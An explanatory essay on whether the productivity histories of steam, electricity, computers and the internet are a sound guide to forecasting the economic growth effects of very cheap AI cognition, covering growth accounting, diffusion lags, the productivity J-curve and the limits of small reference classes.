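# Are electrification, computers and the internet a valid guide to the economic effects of very cheap general cognition?

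## What does it mean to forecast AI's economic effects from earlier technologies?

Economists often base their forecasts of AI's effect on growth on the effects of steam, electricity, computers and the internet. Those technologies took decades to spread, and once their effects showed up in the statistics, they added about one percentage point or less to annual growth. Many economists expect AI to follow the same course. Others, including much of the AI industry, think the comparison is misleading. They argue that electric motors and computers helped people work, whereas AI may come to do the work itself, including the thinking, for very little money.

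Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years, the lowest of the fourteen estimates collected in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says AI could push growth to roughly 10 to 15 percent a year. OODA Loop's brief *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, which quotes him, summarizes an argument that such rates are extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. The American economy has lately grown by two to three percent a year.

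Disagreement about what AI will be able to do explains only part of the difference between forecasts of its economic effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists and 52 AI specialists, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026. The average economist gave a 61 percent probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, where "moderate" already means AI that completes five-day coding jobs and runs semi-autonomous laboratories. The AI specialists gave 62 percent. Yet the economists' median forecast for American growth was 2.5 percent a year, close to the trend. Some of them explained the mismatch by noting that decades passed between the spread of electrification, cars and personal computers and the productivity gains from each. The comparison with earlier technologies therefore has a real influence on these forecasts,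 so it matters whether the comparison is valid.

### The category

Economists class steam, electricity and computing as general-purpose technologies. The standard definition comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992, published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995). Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General Purpose Technologies* (2003) restates its three criteria in plain words: the technology spreads to most sectors (pervasiveness), gets better over time and so keeps lowering its users' costs (improvement), and makes new products and processes easier to invent (innovation spawning). Electricity met all three. Factories in every branch of manufacturing took it up, and once small electric motors became common after 1915, inventors could build household appliances around them.

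The category of general purpose technologies has no sharp boundary. Jovanovic and Rousseau note that most technologies have each of the defining properties to some degree. The two they measured, electricity and information technology, also differ considerably. American manufacturing industries switched to electricity at roughly the same time, while information technology spread quickly in some industries and slowly in others. But the price of information technology fell at least a hundred times faster than the price of electricity had, and patents and trademarks surged far more. Lists of general purpose technologies vary too. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, includes only steam, electricity, and information and communication technology. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) adds the factory system, semiconductors and the discipline of chemical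 engineering.

AI plausibly meets the definition of a general-purpose technology, and Kishtainy thinks it probably does. But the three criteria don't cover whether a technology replaces people or helps them, which is what the two camps disagree about. Someone can accept that AI is a general-purpose technology and still doubt that its effects will be the size of electricity's.

### The outside view

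The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the classic reason to start a forecast from a category of similar cases instead of looking at AI directly. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, he describes leading a team in the 1970s that was writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. He asked everyone on the team to write down how long the draft would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. Then he asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He had known all this when he wrote down his own guess of about two years, and the book took eight.

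Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the team's first method the inside view, which means forecasting from the particulars of the case, such as the chapters already written and the plan for the rest. A forecaster taking the outside view starts instead from what usually happened in similar past cases, called the reference class. The base rate is how often, how fast or how strongly something happened in those cases. The forecaster uses it as an anchor, or starting value, and then adjusts for what is special about the case at hand. Kahneman's example is guessing the height of a woman when you know only that she lives in New York City. You start with the city's average for women, then guess higher if you learn that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team.

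Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. A 2021 article in *Transport Reviews* on delays in major projects describes the remedy, which is to gather similar projects, find the spread of their results, and place the current project within it. Project planners have adopted this method, and *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association's 2005 advice to use it alongside traditional methods.

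For AI, the inside view means reasoning from which tasks the technology can do, what it costs and how fast it improves. Like Kahneman's team, forecasters who reason this way can easily overlook obstacles too varied to foresee one by one. A firm that installs a new system has to retrain people, decide who is responsible for mistakes and perhaps redesign the work. Past technologies met similar obstacles, and their records already include the resulting delays, whether or not anyone can list the causes. This is the best reason for forecasters to begin with history.

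People who borrow Kahneman's method tend to forget two of his cautions. He called the accuracy of the eight-year result a fluke that should not count as evidence for the outside view, and he said the method is valuable only if the reference class is properly chosen. Choosing one was easy for textbooks, because the expert could name quite a few teams doing much the same job. For AI, the class holds a handful of technologies, and whether AI belongs with them is disputed. Adjusting the forecast is also hard. The curriculum expert could say that Kahneman's team was slightly below average, but there is no agreed way to decide how far AI's ability to reason should move a forecast away from the record of earlier technologies such as the electric motor.

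### Spread, productivity and growth

The easiest measure to use in a forecast based on earlier technologies is the number of users. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is its spread through the economy as more people and firms adopt it. Diffusion usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the arrival of electricity in the United States to 1894, when the hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls started up, and find that nearly 70 percent of households had electric service 35 years later. Such figures don't measure depth of use, so a house with one light bulb counts the same as a house with a refrigerator and a washing machine.

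Output is a separate matter, and the usual yardstick is total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from its labour and capital combined. TFP rises when the same workers with the same quantity of equipment produce more. Economists cannot observe it directly. They obtain it by growth accounting, which divides growth in output into parts:

$$g_Y = s_L\, g_L + s_K\, g_K + g_{TFP}$$

Here $g_Y$ is the growth rate of output, $g_L$ and $g_K$ are the growth rates of labour and capital, and $s_L$ and $s_K$ are the shares of national income each receives. Suppose labour receives 60 percent of income and capital 40 percent. If hours worked grow by 0.5 percent and capital by 3 percent, they contribute 1.5 points of growth (0.6 × 0.5 plus 0.4 × 3). If output grows by 2.5 percent, the remaining point is TFP growth.

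The same accounting can isolate one technology's contribution. If computers are treated as a separate kind of capital, earn 2 percent of national income, and their stock grows by 20 percent a year, they contribute 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. The TFP gains of the industries that make computers are then added, along with those of the industries that use them, where these can be identified. The gains in industries that use computers are the hardest to measure, because TFP is whatever remains after the measured inputs and so includes errors and omissions. Growth accounting also covers only what enters gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces. For example, a person who gets free help with a tax form from a chatbot may be better off, but GDP may not record much of that benefit.

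Forecasts of AI's effect use several of these units, and comparisons often mix them. According to MIT Sloan, the business school at Acemoglu's university, his estimate of a 0.7 percent productivity gain over ten years corresponds to about 1.1 percent more GDP, and at most 1.8 percent. These are totals for the decade, so 1.1 percent is only about 0.11 percent a year. The totals can look respectable if they are compared with another forecast's annual figure without being converted.

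A subtler mistake is to confuse the level of income with its rate of growth. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the light bulb. Output per hour grew faster while light bulbs were spreading. Once everyone had them, the extra growth stopped, but output per hour stayed permanently higher. Suppose an invention makes an economy 15 percent richer permanently, in a country that would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year. If the gain arrives over 30 years, it adds about half a point to annual growth. Over 15 years it adds nearly a point, and over five years nearly three. Annual growth therefore depends on both the size of a technology's effect and how quickly it arrives, so a forecaster who borrows "one point a year" from the past is borrowing an assumption about speed as well as size.

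Small differences in annual growth compound into large differences in the size of an economy. Over 15 years, growth of 2 percent a year makes an economy about 35 percent bigger. Doubling income in the same period takes 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise takes 16.6 percent. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) notes that an economy growing at 7 percent doubles about every decade. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that growth of 3.5 percent instead of 2.5 percent would give the United States a GDP of $54.7 trillion in 2050 instead of $43.7 trillion, a quarter more.

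Sustained high growth needs new gains every year, and an invention like the light bulb provides only a one-time gain. Optimists therefore put much weight on AI's role in research. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses a standard model of innovation in which a one-time increase in research effort raises the long-run stock of ideas but not its long-run growth rate. In all three of the paper's scenarios, faster research adds well under one percent to labour productivity by 2030. Korinek, Jones and colleagues call this a likely lower bound because the model omits some of the ways better AI could speed up AI development.

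### Which AI?

The case against the historical comparison rests mostly on very cheap general cognition, which does not exist yet. The term means AI that does most mental work, not only coding or translation, as reliably as a competent person and for a small fraction of the wage. It excludes physical work, so an economy could have very cheap general cognition and still need people to lay bricks.

In much present use of AI, a person decides what to ask for, reads and corrects the answer, and remains responsible for it. Economists call this augmentation, where a machine helps a person with a task, as opposed to automation, where the machine does the task. AI used this way resembles the personal computer, so the computer's record may be a fair place to start. Very cheap general cognition would be closer to an addition to the workforce. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) argues that machines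 historically substituted for physical effort and complemented human thinking, whereas AI increasingly substitutes for the thinking. That contrast is a little too neat, since computers also took over a great deal of clerical arithmetic, but AI does substitute for a wider range of thinking.

Many of the high forecasts assume AI of this stronger kind. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) conclude that growth could plausibly accelerate by an order of magnitude, given systems "capable of broadly substituting for human labor". That condition is stronger still because it includes manual work. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 percent a year with AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work in 2030. They attach no probability to it. Acemoglu's number, by contrast, is based on the tasks he thinks firms could profitably hand to AI within ten years, about 5 percent of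 all tasks in the economy. Treating his figure and theirs as rival answers to the same question therefore misrepresents the disagreement.

Forecasters can also expect a long delay between the arrival of a capability and its economic effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction and checking, therefore treats capability, deployment and the transformation of society separately. It cites a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The gap is hard to take at face value, because the report also notes that rewording a question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. But it does suggest that many respondents expected full automation to come long after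 machines could do every task better than people.

The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey took a similar view. They gave a 14 percent chance to a rapid scenario in which AI by 2030 can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks. Their median growth forecast for that scenario was still only 3.5 percent a year, so at least half of them expected growth no higher than that, which is near the historical record, even with AI far beyond today's. The question assumed that such AI had arrived, so uncertainty about its timing cannot explain the low forecasts, and these economists must have expected something else to hold growth down.

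### Delay, size and range

Whether electricity and computers are a valid guide is really three questions, because a forecaster can take three different anchors from the same history.

Forecasters take three reference points from the history of earlier technologies. The first is the delay between a technology's arrival and its appearance in the productivity figures, for which the usual precedent is the long wait before electric power made factories more productive. The second is how much the technology adds to growth once it does appear. The Forecasting Research Institute cites a rise of 0.6 percentage points in TFP growth during the information technology boom of the late 1990s. The third is the historical range of growth as a whole. Davidson (2021) observes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for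 150 years, a period that includes electrification, the car and the computer.

Forecasts based on earlier technologies could be wrong about how fast AI spreads but right about how much it adds to growth, or the reverse. AI might spread in five years, where electricity took forty, and still add only half a point to growth. Even if it added twice as much as computers did, growth might stay within its historical range, since American growth averaged about 3.5 percent a year from 1992 to 2001. Only a much larger effect would push growth outside that range.

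Forecasters can also argue from the range of past growth rates. In Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen answered a prediction that AI would lift American growth above 20 percent within ten years. He pointed to the half-century after 1870, when electricity and rapid travel gave people an entirely different world, and said he knew of no extreme growth figures from those years. His argument is that even the largest transformations on record left annual growth in a narrow band, so it needs no estimate of what AI can do and no claim that AI resembles a dynamo.

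The range of growth rates that history supports depends on which record one uses. Davidson compares the past 150 years of steady growth with a 10,000-year record in which growth in world output accelerated, and he takes seriously the possibility of explosive growth, meaning more than 30 percent a year for the world as a whole. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu adds that poorer countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10 percent a year. Those countries were copying existing technology, though, and no country at the frontier has grown that fast.

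## How long did steam, electricity, computers and the internet take to raise productivity?

Steam took about 80 years to have its largest effect on productivity, and electricity about 40. Computers took between 25 and 45, depending on which machine one counts from. The reasons for the delay differ. For most of those 80 years, steam engines weren't good enough to do much for the economy. Electric motors were good enough by the 1890s, but factory owners took another thirty years to work out how to use them.

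### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and popular histories put it at the centre of Britain's industrial revolution. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Nicholas Crafts (2003) estimated how much steam contributed to productivity growth, using the growth accounting that economists apply to computers. He added the effect of more horsepower per worker (capital deepening) to the effect of the falling cost of each horsepower.

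A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire textile mill £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, both in 1900 prices. British industry had about 9.7 million steam horsepower by the end of that period, so the saving came to nearly £38 million a year, or 1.84 percent of GDP. Spread over forty years, this added about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth.

Crafts added the effect of capital deepening and then made the same calculation for railways, which at first ran entirely on steam. Together, engines and railways raised annual growth in output per worker by 0.01 percentage points between 1760 and 1800 and by 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830, so steam did almost nothing for productivity in the years usually called the industrial revolution. Its contribution rose to 0.20 points in 1830–50 and 0.38 in 1850–70, then fell to 0.21 in 1870–1910.

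The limits of early steam engines explain most of the delay. Work that took 12.5 pounds of coal with Watt's engine took 5 pounds with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds with those of the early twentieth. Textile mills could not use high pressure economically until a better boiler arrived in the early 1840s. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Steam only drew level with water power in 1830, when engines made up about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital stock. A mill owner with a good river had sensible reasons to keep his water wheel.

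Railways supplied 0.26 of the 0.38 points at steam's peak, within 20 to 40 years of the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester line in 1830. By 1855 Britain had invested the equivalent of 30 percent of a year's GDP in them. One application of a slow technology can therefore spread quickly once the technology is good enough and investors are willing to pay for it.

Crafts put steam's lag at about 80 years. In the version he published the next year, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), he placed the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The two figures are consistent if the first counts to the start of the strong period, 1850–70, and the second to its end. His estimates leave out spillovers, the gains that steam made possible elsewhere in the economy. He thinks these were negligible before 1850, because canals had already let industry gather in Birmingham and Manchester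 and the main textile machines were first developed for other sources of power. Spillovers were probably larger later, when better engines and steamships encouraged bigger factories and more trade. Including them would raise the estimates for the later period and, if anything, make steam's effect on productivity look even more delayed.

### Electricity

In most American factories before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983), which draws on engineering journals of the time, describes how the engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts, which were connected to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done. The shafts and belts turned all day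 even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room or the whole factory.

Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and factories probably first drove machines with it a year later. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The motor made sense because it let the mill draw power from a dam upriver. Electric motors provided less than 1 percent of the horsepower driving American factory machinery in 1889 and about 5 percent in 1899, according to Devine's 1982 report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

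In the second arrangement, group drive, engineers divided the machines into groups and gave each group a short shaft with its own motor. General Electric's works in Schenectady had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops. A shop could now shut off its shafts when it had no work, or run overtime while the rest of the plant stood still. Group drive also allowed new building shapes. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to serve with belts from a central shaft. Electric motors reached 25 percent of factory horsepower in 1909.

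With unit drive, the third arrangement, every machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them. With no belts in the way, overhead cranes could carry material to any part of the floor, and the rooms became brighter and cleaner. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) points out that firms could also put up single-storey buildings. The walls and roof no longer had to carry heavy shafting, and materials could move through the plant in a line. Managers could also rearrange one department without closing the others.

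Electric motors accounted for 53 percent of factory horsepower in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. Devine concludes that unit drive became the most common method only during the 1920s, although no one collected full statistics on it. The horsepower figures measure motor capacity, and unit drive often needed five to seven times as much capacity as group drive because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. The 78 percent figure therefore probably overstates electricity's share of the work.

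Savings on power mattered little, because fuel or purchased electricity made up only half a percent to 3 percent of the cost of a typical product, and the whole cost of driving the machinery less than a tenth. The gains came from the new layouts. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker wrote that manufacturers who had switched to electric drive often reported 20 or 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from enthusiasts speaking at engineering meetings, so they probably describe the better cases. Still, an 1895 estimate of the value of electric motors based on fuel savings would have missed most of their effect.

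Engineers knew this by 1901, but the gains took another twenty years, partly because the old factories still worked. David and Wright attribute the slow pace mostly to the fact that replacing a serviceable plant didn't pay. An owner who added motors to an old building got only part of the benefit, and the rest required a new building. Machines were also a problem because toolmakers had always designed them for belts. In 1904 one engineer was still calling for a complete redesign, and a 1928 textbook noted only a trend towards building the motor into the machine.

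Cheap electricity from outside the factory also came late. In 1909, 64 percent of factories' motor capacity ran on power the factories generated themselves. By 1919, 57 percent ran on purchased power, after large central power stations had brought prices down. Expertise was also scarce, and some power companies had to supply it along with the electricity. In 1905, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free.

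Productivity then rose quickly. David and Wright report that TFP in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1 percent a year. Thirteen of the fourteen main branches of manufacturing sped up, as one would expect from a technology that almost every factory could use. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, statistically linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors. Manufacturing produced roughly a quarter of national output at the time, so half of a five-point rise comes to about 0.6 points a year for the whole economy. This rough estimate leaves out any gains from electricity in homes, shops and offices.

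The rest of the surge had other causes, and David and Wright give most weight to the labour market. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to other prices, was 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier, kept workers longer and increasingly wanted people with a high school education. British factories electrified even faster once the country had a national grid, but TFP growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6 percent a year before 1914 to 1.9 percent in 1924–37. The same technology produced a much smaller surge in a country with different schools, different managers and a weaker economy. A forecaster who attributes the whole American surge of the 1920s to electricity would therefore considerably overstate its effect.

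### Computers and the internet

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity had been growing slowly since the early 1970s, even as businesses filled their offices with computers, and economists came to call this the Solow paradox. In his 1990 paper, David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electric motors, which then supplied about 5 percent of factory power and took almost two more decades to reach half.

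David and Wright later compared the two cases more closely. They cite estimates by Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh that computers provided 0.56 percent of the services of American business equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. On that measure, computers in the late 1980s had got about as far as electricity had in factories at the start of the twentieth century. David and Wright write that this similarity made it too early to be disappointed in computers, but they warn that it did not show that a productivity surge had to follow, or when.

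Productivity growth did then surge. The best-known measurements are by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, two economists at the Federal Reserve, whose updated figures Crafts reproduces in his study of steam. Output per hour in American business, excluding farms, grew by 1.54 percent a year in 1991–95 and 2.43 percent a year in 1996–2001, an acceleration of 0.89 percentage points. Over the same periods, the contribution of information technology (computer hardware, software and telecommunications equipment) rose from 0.87 to 1.79 points. That increase of 0.92 points is slightly larger than the whole acceleration.

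Jorgenson reached a similar result with Mun Ho and Stiroh in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (2008). They attribute to information technology about 1.6 points of the 2.7 percent annual growth in output per hour between 1995 and 2000, and about 1 point of the 2.5 percent between 2000 and 2006. Its contribution was therefore already shrinking, though overall growth slowed only slightly.

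The surge ended around 2004. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013), by David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, estimates that information technology contributed 1.50 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in 1995–2004 and only 0.64 points in 2004–12. Overall growth in output per hour fell from about 3.1 percent a year to about 1.6. The economist John Fernald found that the slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis and was concentrated in industries that make information technology or use a lot of it. This suggests that businesses had already made most of the gains from one round of reorganisation.

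These figures also show that Solow's remark was not quite right. Information technology contributed 0.68 points a year in 1974–90, half of all growth in output per hour at the time. Steam never contributed that much. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, compared steam, electricity and information technology by a single method and found that the contribution of information technology was already relatively large before 1995. Computers were raising measured productivity all along, but people missed it because growth from other sources had collapsed. The comparison is a little unfair to steam, since American statisticians adjust computer prices generously for quality and nobody does the same for steam engines. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds less than 0.2 points a year, too little to change the result.

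Growth accounting has no separate figure for the internet, because the internet affects productivity through computers, software and cables that are already counted. The length of the delay is also unclear, because it depends on the starting date. Researchers linked the first computers of the internet's predecessor network in 1969, but ordinary businesses only began to use the internet widely in the mid-1990s, when the productivity surge began.

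### The three records compared

| Technology | Counted from | Delay before the largest effect | Largest effect on annual productivity growth | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, including railways (Britain) | Watt's patent, 1769 | about 80 years | 0.38 points, 1850–70 | 20 years at the peak, and 0.2 points or more from 1830 to 1910 |
| Electricity (United States) | first sale of electricity, 1882 | about 40 years | in manufacturing, TFP growth rose from under 1 to over 5 percent; very roughly 0.6 points for the whole economy | about 10 years; manufacturing TFP then grew by 2 percent a year |
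| Computers and the internet (United States) | first commercial computers, 1951, or the microprocessor, 1971 | about 45 or 25 years | 1.5 to 1.8 points, which is 0.7 to 0.9 more than just before | about 9 years, 1995–2004 |

The figures for steam and computers measure output per worker or per hour, while those for electricity measure TFP, so they are only roughly comparable. The last row also shows the basis for the rule of "one point or less". Information technology contributed more than one point a year at its peak, but it raised growth by less than one point because it had already been contributing before the surge. Using a number from this record requires knowing whether it measures the total contribution to growth or the increase in growth.

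The delays get shorter from one technology to the next, and studies covering many more technologies also find shorter lags for newer ones. But three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and dating the start of computers to 1971 instead of 1951 shortens their delay by twenty years.

A technology with a small annual effect can still matter a great deal if the effect lasts. Without compounding, steam's annual contributions from 1830 to 1910 add up to about 20 percent, and those of information technology from 1974 to 2012 add up to about 35 percent, in about half the time. In 2003 Crafts thought it premature to say that computers would have the larger total effect, but on these numbers they now have.

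### The productivity J-curve

All of these figures depend on what statisticians count as output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that standard measures understate the productivity gains from a new general-purpose technology at first and overstate them later. Firms that adopt such a technology have to redesign processes, train staff and build up know-how. This work is an investment because it brings returns for years, but most of it isn't counted as investment in the national accounts. At first, official figures therefore include the hours spent on this work but miss most of the know-how it creates. Later, they include the extra output from that know-how but still leave out most of the investment that produced it.

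Suppose, for example, that an economy produces 100 units of goods a year with a fixed number of workers and machines. For five years it moves 2 percent of its effort into redesigning how work is done. Each unit of this effort adds one unit of know-how, which produces 0.2 extra units of goods a year, starting the following year.

| Year | Effort spent on redesign | Know-how at the start of the year | Return on know-how | Measured output |
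|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 98.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.2 | 99.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 1.6 | 99.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 102.0 |

Workers and machines stay the same, so statisticians would attribute every change in output to TFP. They would report a fall of 2 percent in the first year, a slow recovery, and a jump of 2.4 percent in the sixth year, which looks like a tilted J on a graph. But the economy's true productivity did not change in any of these years. At first the economy was producing 98 units of goods and 2 units of know-how, and by the end it was earning an ordinary return on its earlier investment in know-how.

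With workers and machines held constant, the error in any year is roughly

$$g_{true} - g_{measured} \approx \frac{\Delta I}{Y} - \frac{r\,\Delta U}{Y}$$

Here $I$ is the uncounted investment, $U$ is the stock of know-how, $r$ is the yearly return on it and $Y$ is measured output. When firms increase their uncounted investment, the first term is large and official growth is too low. Once the investment levels off while the stock keeps growing, the second term is larger and official growth is too high. In year 6 of the example, investment falls by 2 and the return rises by 0.4, so official growth is 2.4 points too high.

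Real technologies also bring real gains, in addition to this error. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the size of the error for computers. They inferred the hidden investment from stock prices, because investors valued firms with a lot of computer capital at far more than the recorded cost of their assets. With the hidden investment included, American TFP was 11.3 percent higher than the official figure in 2004 and 15.9 percent higher in 2017. These estimates depend on how well stock prices measure know-how, and a high share price can also reflect market power or optimism.

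The J-curve only partly fits electricity. Devine's figures show that output per unit of capital in American manufacturing fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half over the next ten years. But the fall began before any factory had an electric motor, so the costs of adopting electricity can explain only part of it.

Because of the J-curve, low measured productivity growth is weak evidence that a technology has failed when firms are investing heavily in reorganisation. But supporters of a technology that never delivers can also say that the gains are still to come, so this argument is more convincing when separate evidence shows that firms are spending money and time on reorganisation. Correcting the productivity figures for this investment still leaves a real delay. In the example, people had fewer goods to buy for five years.

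### Two percent a year

Even the large surges hardly show over a long enough period. Charles Jones calculated in *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2016) that income per person in the United States grew by about 2.0 percent a year between 1870 and 2007. It grew by 1.8 percent a year before 1929 and 2.2 percent after. Growth was 1.8 percent a year in 1973–95, when economists were puzzling over Solow's remark, and 2.1 percent in 1995–2007, which includes most of the computer boom. The Depression and the Second World War pushed income far off this path for years, but it returned.

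For a forecaster, this is a stronger argument than any single delay or peak. Cowen's point about the half-century after 1870 also holds for the age of computers, and the band is narrower than his argument required. Growth of 2 percent seems to consist of great inventions, and AI seems to be the next one. The sensible forecast for the coming decades would then be about 2 percent, even if AI spread much faster than electricity did.

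The usual reply is that growth might have slowed without the new technologies, in which case each of them raised growth even though the trend stayed steady. Growth accounting can't settle this because, as Crafts notes, it measures how much of the growth that occurred came through a given technology. To estimate how much slower growth would have been without computers, one would have to know what firms would have bought instead, and whether computers encouraged or displaced other investment.

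Some evidence supports the reply. In Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh's growth accounts, everything other than information technology contributed about 2.5 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour between 1959 and 1973, but only about 0.8 points between 1973 and 1995. Computers were growing in importance while the older sources of growth were running down, roughly as the reply describes. The slowdown after 2004, when the contribution of computers shrank and nothing took its place, also fits. Late Victorian Britain provides weaker support. Some writers blame a slowdown there on the gap between steam and electricity, but Crafts finds that steam's weakening reduced British TFP growth by only about 0.1 points a year, and that the evidence for a break in the overall trend is poor.

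Another problem with the steady American line is that it starts in 1870, after growth had already accelerated in Britain. On the estimates Crafts uses, the British economy grew by 0.6 percent a year in 1760–80, 1.7 percent in 1780–1831 and 2.4 percent in 1831–73. A separate article, *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2004), attributes the whole acceleration in labour productivity to technological change, though steam's part in it was small and late. So a group of technologies did once raise the growth rate and keep it higher, though it took most of a century.

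If the reply is right, the 2 percent trend is some guide to total growth but a very poor guide to how much AI will contribute. AI could add a full point a year, more than computers added in the late 1990s, and the economy might still grow by only 2 percent if other sources of growth weakened. Forecasters who add a point for AI to the 2 percent trend are assuming that those other sources will contribute as much as before. They did from 1974 to 2001, when the rest of the economy contributed about 0.65 points a year in each of the periods that Oliner and Sichel measured, but not in the years around 1973.

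## How reliable is a base rate drawn from so few technologies?

Steam took 80 years to have its largest effect, electricity 40 and computers 25, counted from the microprocessor. The average is 48 years, but it is a poor forecast for AI because it comes from only three cases, especially since they differ so much.

Suppose the three delays were random draws from a single distribution. Statisticians have a standard formula for the range in which the next draw should fall. Applied to the logarithms of the delays, so that no delay can come out negative, it is

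$$\exp\left(\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{n}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of the logarithms (3.76), $s$ is their standard deviation, a measure of their spread (0.585), and $n$ is the number of cases. The multiplier $t$ increases as $n$ decreases. With three cases, it is 1.89 for a range that should contain the next case four times out of five. That range is 12 to 154 years. If AI started in 2012, the range for its largest effect would be 2024 to 2166. Thirty past technologies as varied as these three would still give a range of 20 to 94 years, so most of the uncertainty comes from how much the technologies differ.

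Economists also picked these technologies afterwards, because their effects were large. The list therefore includes no failures, whereas Kahneman's curriculum expert knew how many textbook teams had failed. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey give hydrogen fuel cells as an example of a technology that has many of the right characteristics but that engineers have not made efficient enough for wide use.

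This selection makes the typical effect of a promising new technology look larger than it is. Its effect on the apparent delay before the gains arrive is harder to judge. Failed technologies never pay off, so leaving them out makes the wait look shorter. But economists also tend to leave out technologies that spread without trouble. Bekar and colleagues count lasers as a general-purpose technology, because astronomers, shops and hospitals all use them and many inventions depend on them. Firms didn't have to reorganise to use lasers, and no slowdown or surge followed. A list of technologies known for their long delays would miss cases like this and make long delays look more common than they are.

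### A disputed category

Some economic historians doubt that these technologies belong together at all. In *Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?* (2004), Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patents to test whether electricity met that definition. Among American patents from the 1920s, they compared electrical ones with chemical, mechanical and other ones. Patents have to cite the earlier patents they build on. Moser and Nicholas treated a patent as original if it cited few earlier patents, and as general if patents from many industries cited it between 1976 and 2002.

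Electrical patents were more original than other patents and broader in scope when they were new. But later patents cited them less often, from a narrower range of industries and over a shorter period. Chemical patents fitted the definition of a general-purpose technology at least as well. Moser and Nicholas suggested that the productivity surge of the 1920s came from the scientific advances of the late nineteenth century in general, rather than from electricity alone.

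Kander, Enflo and Schön (2007), in *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology*, object that Moser and Nicholas drew conclusions about productivity without measuring it. They also argue that inventors stop citing a technology once everyone takes it for granted. Someone who patents a lamp or a microchip today doesn't cite the electrical patents of the 1880s. This second objection seems decisive against the generality test, because the test gives low scores to the technologies that have spread furthest. Bekar and colleagues add that the line between the categories was doubtful. Moser and Nicholas credited chemistry with an improved electric contact because it used a new alloy, although the contact was part of an electrical system.

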